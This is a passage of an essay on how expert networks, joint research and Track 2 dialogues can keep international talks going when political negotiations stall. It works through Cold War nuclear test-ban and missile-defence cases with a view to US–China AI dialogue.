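# Expert networks, joint research and technical working groups as channels for international AI dialogue when political talks stall

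## What technical channels are and how to judge them

A technical channel is any expert network, joint research project or narrow working group that links people from rival states. Scientists and diplomats have used such channels since the 1950s, first to discuss nuclear weapons and lately to discuss artificial intelligence (AI). The channels attract the most attention during a breakdown, when governments suspend, cancel or let lapse their political talks on a subject. The practical questions then are what experts can still do that governments cannot, and whether any government acts differently as a result.

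A recent case suggests that unofficial dialogues can help restart stalled official talks. Direct talks between the American and Chinese militaries stopped after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. Sarah Beran was then the top China official on President Biden's National Security Council. In KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*, a September 2026 news report, she recalled that the American side used unofficial dialogues to float ideas about how military talks might resume, at what level and on which topics. It then negotiated over those ideas in formal channels. Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to restore the talks at their 2023 summit.

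Unofficial meetings are a good place to try out ideas because nobody in them can bind a government. In his foreword to *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice*, by the former negotiator Peter Jones, George Shultz wrote that he had been wary of such meetings when he was Secretary of State. More than once he had his department tell a foreign government that the United States was not involved in one. After leaving office he took part in some and came to value them as a way to explore new ideas "without committing anyone to anything".

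They also bring together people whom law or policy keeps apart. Jones gives two examples in *The Future of Track Two Diplomacy* (Global Brief, 2015). Influential Israelis and Palestinians first met in unofficial settings, at a time when Israeli law forbade citizens to meet anyone from the Palestine Liberation Organization. People close to South Africa's apartheid government also first met members of the banned African National Congress in unofficial settings.

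Experts cannot sign agreements for their governments or order anyone to keep a promise. In the United States, private citizens may even break the law if, without authority, they deal with a foreign government in order to influence its conduct in a dispute with the United States. The penalty under the Logan Act of 1799 is a fine or up to three years in prison. Scott Kennedy, who takes part in US–China dialogues for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told KPBS that unofficial talks can buy time and prepare the ground but do not make up for a lack of leadership.

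### Tracks and forms

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 means official talks between governments. Track 2 means unofficial talks between private experts, often with access to their governments. Track 1.5 talks are also unofficial, but some serving officials take part in a personal capacity. The numbering goes back to Joseph Montville, an American diplomat who in 1981 wanted a name for unofficial efforts to resolve conflicts. Jones, in *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice*, regrets that Track 2 came to be called "diplomacy", since the participants represent nobody.

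Jones counts some meetings with officials present as Track 2, but *A Primer on Multi-track Diplomacy*, from the United States Institute of Peace, which funds and runs such dialogues, keeps that label for meetings without officials. The narrower usage is more helpful here because having an official in the room affects the dialogue. He hears the other side's ideas directly, but people may speak less freely in front of him, and his government can order him to stay home when relations worsen. The NTI, which works on nuclear risks, describes a Track 1.5 nuclear dialogue between the US and China that brings together think-tank experts, retired officials, and serving civilian and military officials. A process can also change track. The Oslo talks between Israelis and Palestinians began as Track 2 and ended in 1993 as an official negotiation.

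Channels on the same track can differ in the work that people do together, and for technical subjects this matters at least as much as the track. An expert network is a set of people who know one another's work and keep in touch but have no common task, such as heart surgeons who meet at the same congress every year and call each other about difficult cases in between. Joint research gives people from both sides a shared piece of work, as when two hospitals run a drug trial to a single protocol and pool their results. A narrow working group is a standing group, official or unofficial, whose mandate covers only one technical question, such as the engineers from competing firms who settle the dimensions of an electric plug.

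These forms overlap, and a network may well lead to a working group. But a breakdown in political talks is likely to affect them differently. A network can continue by letter and telephone. Joint research needs money, visas and often permission to move equipment or data, all of which a government can withhold. A working group with an official mandate may lose it suddenly.

Dialogue about AI poses a further difficulty because the subject matter is itself worth stealing. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at the time. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. Compute means the chips and computing time used to train and run such models. *Topics for Track IIs*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), warns that participants in a dialogue about advanced AI might spread knowledge of how to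 build more dangerous systems or reveal how capable their own country's systems are. It therefore recommends topics that give little away, including the audits that developers arrange before release, the governance of safety tests, and methods for detecting when a system behaves abnormally. A narrow mandate thus helps protect sensitive information as well as keep the discussion focused.

A technical channel also needs people who can discuss technical questions. Xu and Sun (2024) observed in *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue* that most participants in recent US–China Track 2 talks on AI came from foreign policy and the military, with few from science or industry. They argued for more of both, and for joint research on problems such as algorithmic bias and faked video, partly in the hope that scientists would depoliticise the conversation. Theorists, too, disagree about whether scientists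 can do this once a subject has become a matter of national rivalry.

### How unofficial talk might reach policy

Jones writes in Global Brief that unofficial dialogues have influence by transferring ideas, and sometimes people. The more obvious route is the transfer of ideas, in which a participant goes home and briefs an official, writes a confidential memo, or argues the point in a newspaper. Since officials distrust ideas from outside the bureaucracy, organisers like to invite retired senior officials, who can still get a hearing. The transfer of people takes longer. Someone who spent years in unofficial meetings becomes an official or adviser and brings what they learned there. Jones points to the 2015 nuclear agreement between Iran and six world powers, in which some negotiators on both sides had met earlier in Track 2 discussions.

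Retired senior officials, like others close to government, can pass ideas on easily but tend to think as the government does. Independent people may have fresher ideas, but nobody in office knows or trusts them. Practitioners call this the autonomy dilemma, and no choice of participants avoids it.

Political scientists use the idea of an epistemic community to explain why officials listen to experts. In *Introduction*, which opens a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, Haas (1992) defined it as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some domain and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy. Its members share values, beliefs about what causes what, standards for judging evidence, and a common policy project. Economists as a whole do not meet this demanding definition, though Keynesians may. Interest groups do not meet it either. Haas supposed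 that members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the debate if the evidence undermined their causal beliefs, while a lobby would carry on. American and Chinese foreign-policy specialists who agree on little except the value of meeting can hold a Track 2 dialogue, but they are not an epistemic community, so one cannot assume that the theory applies to them.

In Haas's account, a crisis, a failed policy or a scientific surprise leaves decision makers unsure how a problem works, and even where their own interests lie. They turn to specialists, who explain causes and likely consequences and so narrow the options that seem sensible. Some specialists then take posts in ministries and international secretariats, and their view of the problem outlasts the crisis. Governments that have listened to the same community of specialists find it easier to coordinate.

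Experts can develop the ideas behind an international agreement within one country before meeting their foreign counterparts. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, argued that American specialists worked out the theory of nuclear arms control at home, that the US government selected it as the basis for negotiation, and that the ideas then spread to the Soviet Union and into the 1972 treaty on missile defences. On this account, the US government's selection of the theory was the decisive step. International meetings such as Pugwash, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War, might help spread an idea, but a government had to adopt it. Adler also found that the American community consisted of several factions with common rivals, so experts do not seem to need perfect agreement.

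There are good reasons to doubt how much experts can do to promote cooperation, and Haas himself gave several. One school of thought holds that leaders who need knowledge defer to whoever offers credible technical advice, while another holds that they defer only to advice that serves ends they already have. An official may consult experts to justify a policy he has already chosen, to spread the blame if it fails, or to delay a decision. Experts may also advise against cooperation, as they did on international commodity agreements, where they agreed that the parties would not gain jointly and the attempt at coordination collapsed.

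In older studies of contacts between officials and specialists in different countries, scholars could not show that these contacts independently influenced outcomes. They also found that the links weakened as an issue became more politically important. If this pattern is general, technical channels work best on issues with little political importance, and AI in 2026 is not one of them. Haas's emphasis on shocks suggests the opposite, because leaders are likely to want technical advice after a frightening incident. Both could be true at different times in the same rivalry, which is a reason to examine cases individually.

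### Four tests

It is hard to say what would count as evidence that a dialogue was not useful. In *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice*, Jones devotes a chapter to transfer and evaluation and calls measuring results a particularly difficult area for the field. Four separate tests make evaluation easier.

| Test | Question | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity | Did the channel go on meeting or working through the breakdown? | Dated minutes, attendance lists, letters and joint papers from the period |
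| Message transfer | Did ideas or warnings from the channel reach people who decide? | Memos in government archives; memoirs and diaries, above all those of the officials who received the message |
| Technical result | Did the channel produce a method, dataset or text that governments later used? | The product itself, laid beside the treaty, standard or statement that adopted it |
| Policy effect | Did a government act differently from how it would have acted without the channel? | A comparison with what would probably have happened anyway |

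A channel can pass one test and fail another. A network may meet every year through a long breakdown in political talks without ever reaching a minister. Another group may get a warning to a president through a single conversation and never meet again. Continuity also has to be judged with some care, because an organisation can keep its name and its annual conference after one side has stopped coming.

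Evidence that a channel carried messages is often secret. Confidential briefings reach the archives late, if anyone wrote them down. Historians of the Cold War can now use such records, but nobody outside government will see the equivalent records on AI for decades. An AI channel may therefore look weaker than a nuclear one only because its files are still closed. In such a case, it is fairer to conclude that the channel has not been shown to work than that it failed.

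The last test matters most, and it is the one channels pass least often. According to Haas, a serious attempt to apply it involves identifying who belonged to the expert group and what they believed, tracing what they did, and showing where and when they influenced decision makers. The researcher then looks for credible alternatives that their influence ruled out, and for other explanations of the same decision. A robust study also compares countries or organisations where the group was active with others where it was not, and looks at policy before, during and after its activity.

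By Beran's account, unofficial dialogues continued while the military talks were stalled, and ideas passed between those dialogues and the White House, so the case provisionally passes the first two tests. But her account doesn't show that the dialogues helped restore the military talks. Both presidents may have had their own reasons for wanting the talks back, and they might have agreed in 2023 without any help from Track 2. Jones, in Global Brief, acknowledges a similar limit in the case of Iran. He thinks the unofficial dialogues probably did not cause the nuclear agreement, but he is certain they helped prepare for it, because the negotiators already understood one another's concerns. That is plausible, but only a comparison with negotiators who lacked such experience could show how much it helped.

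### Who wrote the record

The first of three biases in the evidence is that people tend to write up successes. An organiser whose dialogue preceded a treaty has more reason to publish than one whose dialogue petered out. Scholars have not fully corrected for this. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, found that most research after Haas kept to groups of scientists and to single case studies, which offer no comparison with what happens where experts are absent. Shultz believed there was also an opposite bias, because good unofficial work is quiet and few people hear of it, while bad work becomes notorious. He may be right about dialogues nobody has heard of, but for the famous ones, exaggeration seems the greater danger.

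The second bias is that accounts of these channels come from people involved in them. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general, told KPBS that the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons was possible only because of years of quiet Track 2 dialogue. Shanahan took part in such dialogues, and Jones runs one between Indians and Pakistanis. Beran spoke as a former official, which makes her a better witness to what reached the government, but by 2026 she was about to become president of a committee that organises Track 2 talks with China. Their testimony may be true, but it needs support from a document from the time or from someone who gains nothing by the claim.

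Formal evaluations are also close to the projects they assess. In *Track 2 Dialogues*, Fisher, Tadevosyan and Cuhadar (2023) reviewed the evidence on dialogue for the United States Institute of Peace, drawing on an earlier study of more than 100 projects that the institute itself had funded. They acknowledged that some of the evidence is dubious and that there is none on some aspects of effectiveness. Their review also concentrated on conflicts between identity groups, so even its firmer findings may not apply to physicists or computer scientists.

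The third bias, and the hardest to remove, is that channels often exist because governments already want them. Governments pay for some of the travel and decide whether serving officials may attend. Practitioners at USIP advise that dialogues succeed most when they have some connection to the formal policy process. This is sensible advice for organisers, but that connection makes it hard to isolate a dialogue's effect. Suppose a government has privately decided to resume talks. It lets its experts travel, they meet, and the talks resume. The experts appear to have brought this about, even though the government had made its decision before they met. The more informative cases are those where a government merely tolerated or disliked a channel, and those where experts kept meeting for years while policy stayed the same.

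## Pugwash, the Geneva experts and missile defence, 1955–1972

Governments set up the first large expert talks between the Cold War rivals. By 1957 the United States and the Soviet Union saw a ban on nuclear tests as a possible first step towards arms control. The United States wanted a working system for detecting secret tests before it signed anything, while the Soviet Union wanted the ban first. In April 1958 President Eisenhower proposed that scientists from both sides study the technical problem. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, objected that experts could not solve political problems, but accepted in May.

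*Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) explains that the invitation was ambiguous. Eisenhower called such studies "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". Soviet officials took this to mean that a treaty would automatically follow the meeting, whereas the Americans wanted to find out whether a treaty was feasible. The two sides chose their delegations accordingly. The Americans sent scientists, with three fairly junior diplomats as observers. The Soviet team, led by the geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov, included Semyon Tsarapkin, a very senior diplomat.

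### Telling a bomb from an earthquake

The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958, with scientists from four Western and four Eastern countries. They agreed fairly easily on how to detect tests in the air and the sea, using sound, radio waves or radioactive debris. A bomb that explodes deep enough underground releases no debris, so it can be detected only by its seismic waves. The experts had data from just one such explosion, the American test Rainier of September 1957, with a yield of 1.7 kilotons (the Hiroshima bomb had about 15).

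Seismologists can work out where an event occurred from the times at which the fastest seismic wave, the P-wave, reaches several stations. To identify the cause, the experts of 1958 accepted only one criterion, the direction in which the ground first moves. An explosion pushes outwards on all sides, so the ground should first rise at every distant station. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slip past each other, pushing in some directions and pulling in others, so the ground should first drop at some stations. One clear drop therefore shows that an event was an earthquake. A set of rises proves much less, because there may be no station where the drop occurred, or background noise may have hidden it. Western delegates also pointed out that anyone could reverse a station's reading by switching a few wires, so they refused to rely on stations run by the country under suspicion.

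Fedorov proposed 100 to 110 control posts, spaced to pick up the sound of explosions in the atmosphere, and thought existing earthquake stations would be enough to detect the rest. Two young American physicists calculated that the world would need about 650 stations to identify 90 per cent of events equivalent to one kiloton or more. Fedorov indicated that Moscow would not accept that. Sir William Penney, who led the British delegation, then proposed a compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land, each with about ten seismometers, and ten ships. According to *Geneva Report* (1958), a press dispatch in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past, the posts would be between 1,000 and more than 3,500 kilometres apart. Penney expected his network to identify 90 per cent of earthquakes as strong as a five-kiloton blast. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the unidentified ones, which the Soviet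 side estimated at 20 a year and the American side at 100.

The conference adopted a version of Penney's plan and declared a workable control system technically feasible. A CIA account of the meeting describes several of the technical agreements as Soviet political concessions. The experts did not settle who would order an inspection. The West wanted every suspicious event to trigger one, and the Soviet Union wanted a commission to decide case by case, with a veto for each member.

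### How the agreement came apart

Formal negotiations opened in Geneva on 31 October 1958. That month the United States had carried out the Hardtack II test series, which included several underground explosions, and its negotiators presented the results in January 1959. First motions were harder to read than the experts had assumed, and more earthquakes than they had estimated, by a wide margin, produced signals as strong as a given bomb's. On these figures, the Geneva network would reach its 90 per cent mark at about 20 kilotons instead of five. Carl Romney, a seismologist with the US Air Force, told Congress that between 700 and 3,000 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions.

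Albert Latter and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the Air Force, raised another difficulty. When a bomb explodes in tightly packed rock, it crushes and permanently deforms the rock around it, and much of the shock passes into the ground. Latter's group calculated that in a large enough cavity the pressure on the walls would stay low enough for the rock to spring back. This effect, called decoupling, might shrink the seismic signal by a factor of up to 300, so that a 300-kiloton bomb would look like a one-kiloton bomb. An American panel under Lloyd Berkner thought a tenfold reduction more realistic, and experiments in 1960 with chemical explosives in cavities supported the principle but gave a factor below 300.

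Soviet diplomats refused for months to discuss the new data. In November 1959 they gave way, and the experts met again as Technical Working Group 2. Barth (1998), in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, used the verbatim records to reconstruct their quarrel, much of which concerned the relation between an explosion's yield *Y*, in kilotons, and its seismic magnitude *M*. From the same explosions the two sides drew different formulas:

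- American: *M* = 3.65 + log *Y*
- Soviet: *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*

At 20 kilotons the formulas differ by only about a tenth of a magnitude, but at one kiloton, where log *Y* is zero, they differ by 0.55. Earthquakes become roughly ten times as common with each one-unit drop in magnitude, so a gap of 0.55 means about three and a half times as many earthquakes that must be distinguished from a small bomb. The Americans estimated 25,000 such earthquakes a year worldwide, and the Soviet scientists estimated 7,400, which they later cut to 3,000. The 1958 conference had estimated 10,000.

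The Soviet scientists got their higher magnitudes partly by excluding small explosions and readings taken between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres away. They had a physical reason for excluding those readings, because the structure of the upper mantle weakens the waves at that range, but doing so also suited their government. The Americans insisted on using every reading, and the statistician John Tukey told his Soviet colleagues that hardly any statistician would accept their procedure. The two sides also disagreed about the quality of the American seismograph and the cavity theory. One Soviet scientist suggested that a cavity might even strengthen the signal.

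Barth found that on the disputed questions every scientist took his own country's side. This is a problem for the theory of epistemic communities, which holds that shared standards of evidence lead experts to common conclusions. Hans Bethe vocally supported arms control and Latter openly opposed a test ban, yet they presented the cavity theory to the Soviet delegation together. Barth found no instruction telling the Americans to disagree and no sign that the Soviet scientists doubted their own arguments. The data were so limited that sincere people could interpret them as their governments would have wished.

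The American estimates were much too pessimistic. Richards and Zavales report that by the early 1970s seismologists could distinguish almost all earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China from five-kiloton explosions. Romney had expected 100 to 500 a year that they could not distinguish. Later measurements put a typical one-kiloton explosion in Nevada at magnitude 3.92, about halfway between the values from the two 1959 formulas, as far as the scales can be compared. Richards and Zavales also calculate that the network proposed in 1958 would have performed about ten times better than the United States thought necessary in 1963. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of that year still allowed underground tests, partly because officials thought nobody could monitor them. The Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission also opposed a ban for other reasons, so better seismology might not have been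 enough to secure one.

The experts' work entered the negotiations. In early 1960 both governments accepted a ban on underground tests above magnitude 4.75, though they disagreed about smaller tests and about inspections. American experts thought this magnitude corresponded to about 20 kilotons. At the main Soviet test site it later turned out to correspond to about 2.5 kilotons, so the Soviet government had offered to restrict itself far more than anyone knew. The dispute also transformed seismology. The Berkner Panel called for much more research, and the United States paid for a worldwide network of about 125 standard stations. After two decades of work on exchanging seismic data, governments adopted a system for the comprehensive test ban treaty of 1996 that has 170 seismic stations, nearly as many as Penney had wanted.

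### Invited individuals

Pugwash began outside government, with a 1955 manifesto in which Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein warned of the danger of nuclear war and called on scientists to meet. Two years later, 22 scientists met in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia, at the home of the industrialist Cyrus Eaton, who paid for the conference. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the American bomb project on moral grounds, helped to organise it and became secretary general. Rotblat (2001) recalled that Western and Soviet scientists had scarcely any relations under Stalin, so preparations could begin only after Stalin died in 1953. The historian Kraft (2018) likewise describes Pugwash as a rare channel between East and West at first, and only later a forum for unofficial nuclear diplomacy.

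Participants came by invitation, spoke for themselves and met in private. The physicist Leo Szilard, who attended the first conference, had worried that the Russians would recite official views and force the Americans to answer in kind. He recalled learning more from the informal conversations than from the public sessions, because a man could listen and reply with a frown or a smile without having to say anything. Size seems to have mattered too. Dyson (1962), in *Pugwash 1962*, compared that year's small, informal conference in Cambridge with the large, formal one in London a month later, and reported that everyone who had attended both found the small one much more useful.

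The Soviet participants were less free than the format implied. *The paradox of state strength* (Evangelista, 1995) cites files from the Communist Party's Central Committee that trace one invitation. On 5 January 1960, just after the Geneva working group had ended in dispute, Rotblat wrote to a senior Soviet academician to propose a Pugwash meeting in Geneva that would help resolve the technical disagreements in the official talks. Three weeks later the president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences and Fedorov, who had led the Soviet side in the working group, asked the Central Committee to approve a delegation. The Party's Secretariat took up the request in February. The Soviet government hoped to use Pugwash for propaganda and tried, with mixed success, to dictate what its delegates said. Its interest also gave the delegates an audience at home, provided they did not stray so far from the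 official line that they lost permission to travel.

### Cuba and the black boxes

In 1989 a *Financial Times* article said that during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a group of American scientists, working through British colleagues in Pugwash, had passed the Russians an offer to withdraw American missiles from Turkey if the Soviet missiles left Cuba. The blog post *Pugwash role in Cuban Missile Crisis* (2009) compares this with Rotblat's own 1972 account, which does not mention missiles in Turkey. Rotblat wrote that he called an emergency meeting of influential American and Soviet scientists, spent several days on the telephone to Washington and Moscow, and quickly won approval from the highest authorities. The crisis ended before the scientists could meet, and Rotblat concluded that it was impossible to say how useful the meeting would have been.

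Both versions could be true, but only Rotblat's comes from someone directly involved, and he had every reason to make the strongest case he could for Pugwash. There is also good evidence that the offer about Turkey went by another route, when Robert Kennedy, the President's brother, made it privately to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, on 27 October. Until someone finds a document in an American or Soviet archive, one can reasonably say only that Pugwash did not hold an emergency meeting but was able to arrange one, and that this ability had some value.

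The claim about seismic stations is much better documented. At the London conference in September 1962, three American and three Soviet scientists proposed automatic stations with sealed instruments, soon known as black boxes. The stations would record tremors inside a nuclear-armed country without any staff, which might reduce the need for foreign inspectors, whom Moscow regarded as spies.

Within the month the idea had reached both leaders. In *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962), Khrushchev asked the President whether he had noticed the suggestion at the recent Pugwash conference, and said the Soviet Union could accept it, with two or three stations on the territory of each nuclear power. He added that prominent American scientists and the Soviet participants had approved it, so the two governments could move quickly. The surviving copy is undated, but Kennedy's reply refers to it as a message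 of 28 September. On the tape of *Meeting on the Soviet Union on 29 September 1962*, from the Presidential Recordings Digital Edition, Kennedy reads parts of the message aloud to his advisers, and one asks whether "those automatic stations" would make a pause in underground testing more acceptable.

Kennedy answered on 8 October, two weeks before he announced the discovery of the missiles in Cuba. His *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev* called the Pugwash suggestions interesting, but his scientists wanted many more than two or three stations, as well as some on-site inspections. Harold Macmillan, the British Prime Minister, largely agreed. According to a report in Papers Past, he told Parliament in November that sealed instruments might reduce the number of unexplained tremors but would not remove the need for verification.

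By December Kennedy had grown cooler. Khrushchev had described the black box as a British proposal to which the United States had agreed. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, replied that he had heard of it as a Soviet proposal, which some American scientists had merely discussed. He added that none of those who signed the statement had represented the government and none was a seismologist. He also objected that all three sites Khrushchev offered lay outside the zones with the most earthquakes. Stations there would help to detect events, but they had to be near where earthquakes happen to show that a tremor was an earthquake.

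Khrushchev agreed in January to move two of the stations. By then the two sides were arguing over the number of inspections to allow each year. Khrushchev offered two or three, and the Americans wanted eight to ten. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* reports that the United States later came down to seven, but that the talks still stalled. According to the Federation of American Scientists' newsletter from early 1963, Washington viewed the black box cautiously, as a supplement to inspections.

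The idea predated 1962. The Berkner Panel's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement* of March 1959, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, had already suggested a network of unmanned stations 170 kilometres apart. Pugwash may have added a version that a Soviet government could accept without appearing to give in to an American demand. If Kennedy's information was right, however, Moscow had planted the proposal and then cited the scientists' approval as evidence that it was reasonable. The meeting also had some connection to official business, since Khrushchev credited the idea to two British scientists, one of them Penney.

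### The argument about missile defence

Participants and historians make their strongest claim for Pugwash in the case of missile defence. In 1962 the Soviet Union began to place anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which intercept and destroy incoming missiles, around Moscow (Gronlund 2023, *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too*). The United States later prepared to deploy its own system, Sentinel.

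Some American scientists had come to think that these defences would make both countries less safe, for two reasons. First, each new defence provokes more missiles, because if one side can shoot down a hundred warheads, the other can restore its position by building a hundred more, which is usually cheaper than building the defence. Second, in a crisis, a defence that could never stop a full attack might cope with the weaker retaliation of an enemy who has already lost most of his missiles. If both sides have defences, each therefore does better by striking first, and each knows that the other is aware of this.

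In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty, which allowed each of them only two defended sites, one around its capital and one around a missile field. They cut this to one site each in 1974, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argued in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that unofficial meetings helped bring the treaty about. In his account, American scientists persuaded influential Soviet colleagues, who took the argument to the Soviet leadership, which agreed to limits partly for that reason.

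Americans had worked out the idea at home, as one would expect from Adler's account of arms control, before they took it to Pugwash to convince others.

There is good evidence that Soviet scientists were persuaded, though it comes largely from Americans. By most accounts, the head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation was deeply sceptical in January 1964. He was more sympathetic later that year, after further informal meetings, and two American scientists who had met him before and after attributed the change to those conversations. Much of the contact took place in the Soviet-American Disarmament Study group, a small offshoot of Pugwash that began in 1964. Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist, led the American side, and Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, led the Soviet side. Evangelista interviewed Jack Ruina, another American participant, in 1988 and Doty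 in 1993, more than twenty years after the events.

Soviet scientists could also have met the argument in print. Gronlund thinks a 1968 *Scientific American* article by Bethe and Richard Garwin influenced them. Evangelista himself found Soviet citizens who turned against missile defence by reading and thinking for themselves, without attending Pugwash, though he regards them as unusually independent. A scientist loyal to official doctrine probably needed to hear the case from someone he trusted, who would explain why it served Soviet interests as well as American ones.

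It is harder to show that the argument then reached the leadership. Soviet participants, or their superiors in the Academy, knew the men around Leonid Brezhnev, the Party leader, and Alexei Kosygin, the Prime Minister. At a Pugwash conference in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits on missile defence and a Soviet military official argued against them, and their disagreement came to the leaders' attention. Soviet officials attended a meeting of the study group that December. One Soviet participant in Pugwash was a KGB agent, and Evangelista suggests that he could have reported directly to the leadership. This evidence shows that scientists had opportunities to make the case to Brezhnev or Kosygin. There is hardly any record of them doing so, though this may simply reflect Soviet secrecy.

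The scientists' discussions do not seem to have persuaded the Soviet leadership by June 1967. That month, President Johnson and his Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, met Kosygin at Glassboro, New Jersey, and urged limits on missile defence. Kosygin rejected the idea, arguing that defensive weapons saved lives and that offensive weapons should be limited instead. The head of the Soviet delegation had begun to change his mind three years earlier. Yet by the middle of 1968 Moscow had agreed to talks on both kinds of weapon, and Soviet officials later justified limits with the same strategic reasoning that the Americans had used.

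Soviet leaders may have learned that reasoning from their scientists. They could equally well have learned it from McNamara, who had explained it to Kosygin in person, or adopted the Americans' language to ease the negotiations without believing it.

Soviet leaders may have signed for several other reasons. Missile defence was expensive and did not work well. Soviet projects had disappointed, and if the leaders' technical advisers had already written the technology off, the country would have given up almost nothing by signing. Brezhnev and Kosygin also wanted an arms-control success for its own sake. Another possibility is that American construction did more to bring about the treaty than any argument about stability. President Nixon cancelled Sentinel in 1969, after fierce opposition near the proposed sites in which scientists played a large part, but he replaced it with Safeguard, which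 his administration defended partly as a bargaining chip with the Soviet Union.

Evangelista considers these alternatives and finds none of them decisive. He is probably right that wanting an agreement would not by itself have led a government to give up a weapon it believed in. But his case depends on Soviet leaders still having some faith in missile defence around 1970, and the surviving evidence does not settle whether they did. The scientists' argument may well have been decisive if they did, but if they had already given up on the technology, the treaty would probably have come without Pugwash.

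His claims therefore need to be judged separately. There is strong evidence that the meetings changed the minds of some Soviet participants and built trust among them. There is weaker evidence that they would not have changed their minds otherwise, and that they influenced their government. Nobody has shown that the two governments used Pugwash to exchange information about their plans for missile defence. Scholars chose this case because it looked like a triumph, so it is a poor guide to what such a channel usually achieves, though it does indicate what one can achieve at its best.

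In *Strange Stability* (2025), the historian Benjamin Wilson questions whether such influence did any good. He argues that American arms-control advisers, many of whom worked closely with the defence establishment, ended up legitimising large arsenals. Their theory of stability made it respectable for each side to keep enough missiles to destroy the other after absorbing an attack. The ABM Treaty fits that description, since it protected the missiles' ability to get through. The Soviet stockpile continued to grow quickly after 1972. But the treaty was part of the first bilateral agreement on strategic arms between the two countries, and it made later negotiations easier. Wilson's criticism also assumes that the advisers mattered, so it challenges the belief that they did good more than it challenges Evangelista's claim.

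### Pugwash and the Geneva experts on the four tests

Pugwash kept meeting when official arms talks stalled. After the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968, President Johnson called off the opening of negotiations on strategic arms, which did not begin until November 1969. Pugwash's agenda for the *Nineteenth Conference, Sochi, USSR*, held in 1969, included the problems of a freeze on offensive and defensive systems, which was close to the subject of the delayed talks.

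| Channel | Continuity | Message transfer | Technical result | Policy effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva experts, 1958–1959 | No: they met when governments wanted them to | Yes, as official delegations | Yes: a control system on which both sides based proposals | Mixed: they helped to open the talks, and their later dispute helped to block a full ban |
| Pugwash in the Cuban crisis, 1962 | Contact by telephone, no meeting | Approval for a meeting, on Rotblat's word; no proven message | None | Not shown |
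| Pugwash and the black boxes, 1962–1963 | Not tested by a breakdown | Yes, in the leaders' own letters | Partly: a proposal both governments discussed, without a treaty to put it in | Small: Soviet offers of stations, but no ban on underground tests |
| Pugwash and the study group on missile defence, 1964–1972 | Yes for Pugwash, after August 1968 | Probable, with little direct evidence | None: the argument came from the United States and the treaty text from official negotiators | Possible; depends on what Soviet leaders still believed about missile defence |

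The black-box proposal has the best evidence of any case here, but it changed little. Both leaders knew of it within weeks and discussed it seriously, but they still could not agree on how many inspectors to admit. The governments did reach a treaty on missile defence, though the scientists' part in it is still only inferred.

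## Seismologists in Geneva while test-ban talks stopped, 1976–1996

Experts continued to meet about verification after the quarrel of 1959. Scientists kept coming to the disarmament conference in Geneva, a standing body of about thirty states, to compare methods of telling explosions from earthquakes. After one such meeting in July 1973, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelson, two young researchers at Sweden's defence research establishment, concluded that occasional meetings would never produce anything definite. According to *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), they wanted a continuous group with a consistent agenda and a clear mandate from governments.

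Rodolfo Console, an Italian seismologist who wrote a history of the group, attended both the 1973 meeting that led to it and its last session. He drew on Dahlman's published account, and two other insiders reviewed his text, so his history is the members' own version. The conference's papers and two confidential reports by a Canadian delegate provide a check on it.

### A mandate without a verdict

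Sweden made its proposal on 22 April 1976, and the conference set up the Group of Scientific Experts (GSE) on 22 July. The United Nations' *Report of the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament* (1976) prints the decision in full. The experts were to specify five parts of an international monitoring system:

1. a worldwide network of seismic stations, chosen from existing and planned ones
2. the data that the stations would have to supply
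3. the means of sending those data quickly
4. the centres that would receive and process them
5. the cost

The experts were also to estimate, by experiment if necessary, how well such a system would detect and identify events. The conference told them not to assess whether that was good enough to verify a test ban, which was for governments to judge. Their responsibility was to be "purely scientific". They were to seek consensus, but anyone who disagreed could add their own view to a report.

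The decision also stated that nominating an expert did not commit a government to the view that the measures were adequate. Even Sweden, which wanted a test ban, had put a similar disclaimer in its own draft. The Conference of the Committee on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Seven Hundred and Fourth Meeting* (1976) suggests why the disclaimer was useful. At that meeting, the British delegate described an "area of darkness", below a magnitude of a little over 4, in which nobody could tell an earthquake from a bomb. He believed that in some circumstances an explosion as large as 50 kilotons could fall in this range, so states could not adequately verify a ban with their own seismic stations. He then welcomed the Swedish proposal, which he could hardly have done if joining the group had meant accepting that seismology was sufficient.

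### Politics in the seismology

Experts from 17 countries, including the United States and Britain but not the Soviet Union, attended the first session in August 1976. A Soviet expert joined at the second session, in February 1977. The group usually met twice a year, for a week or two at a time. By 1984 thirty states had sent experts, including China as an observer. Ulf Ericsson of Sweden chaired the group until his death in November 1982, and Dahlman succeeded him.

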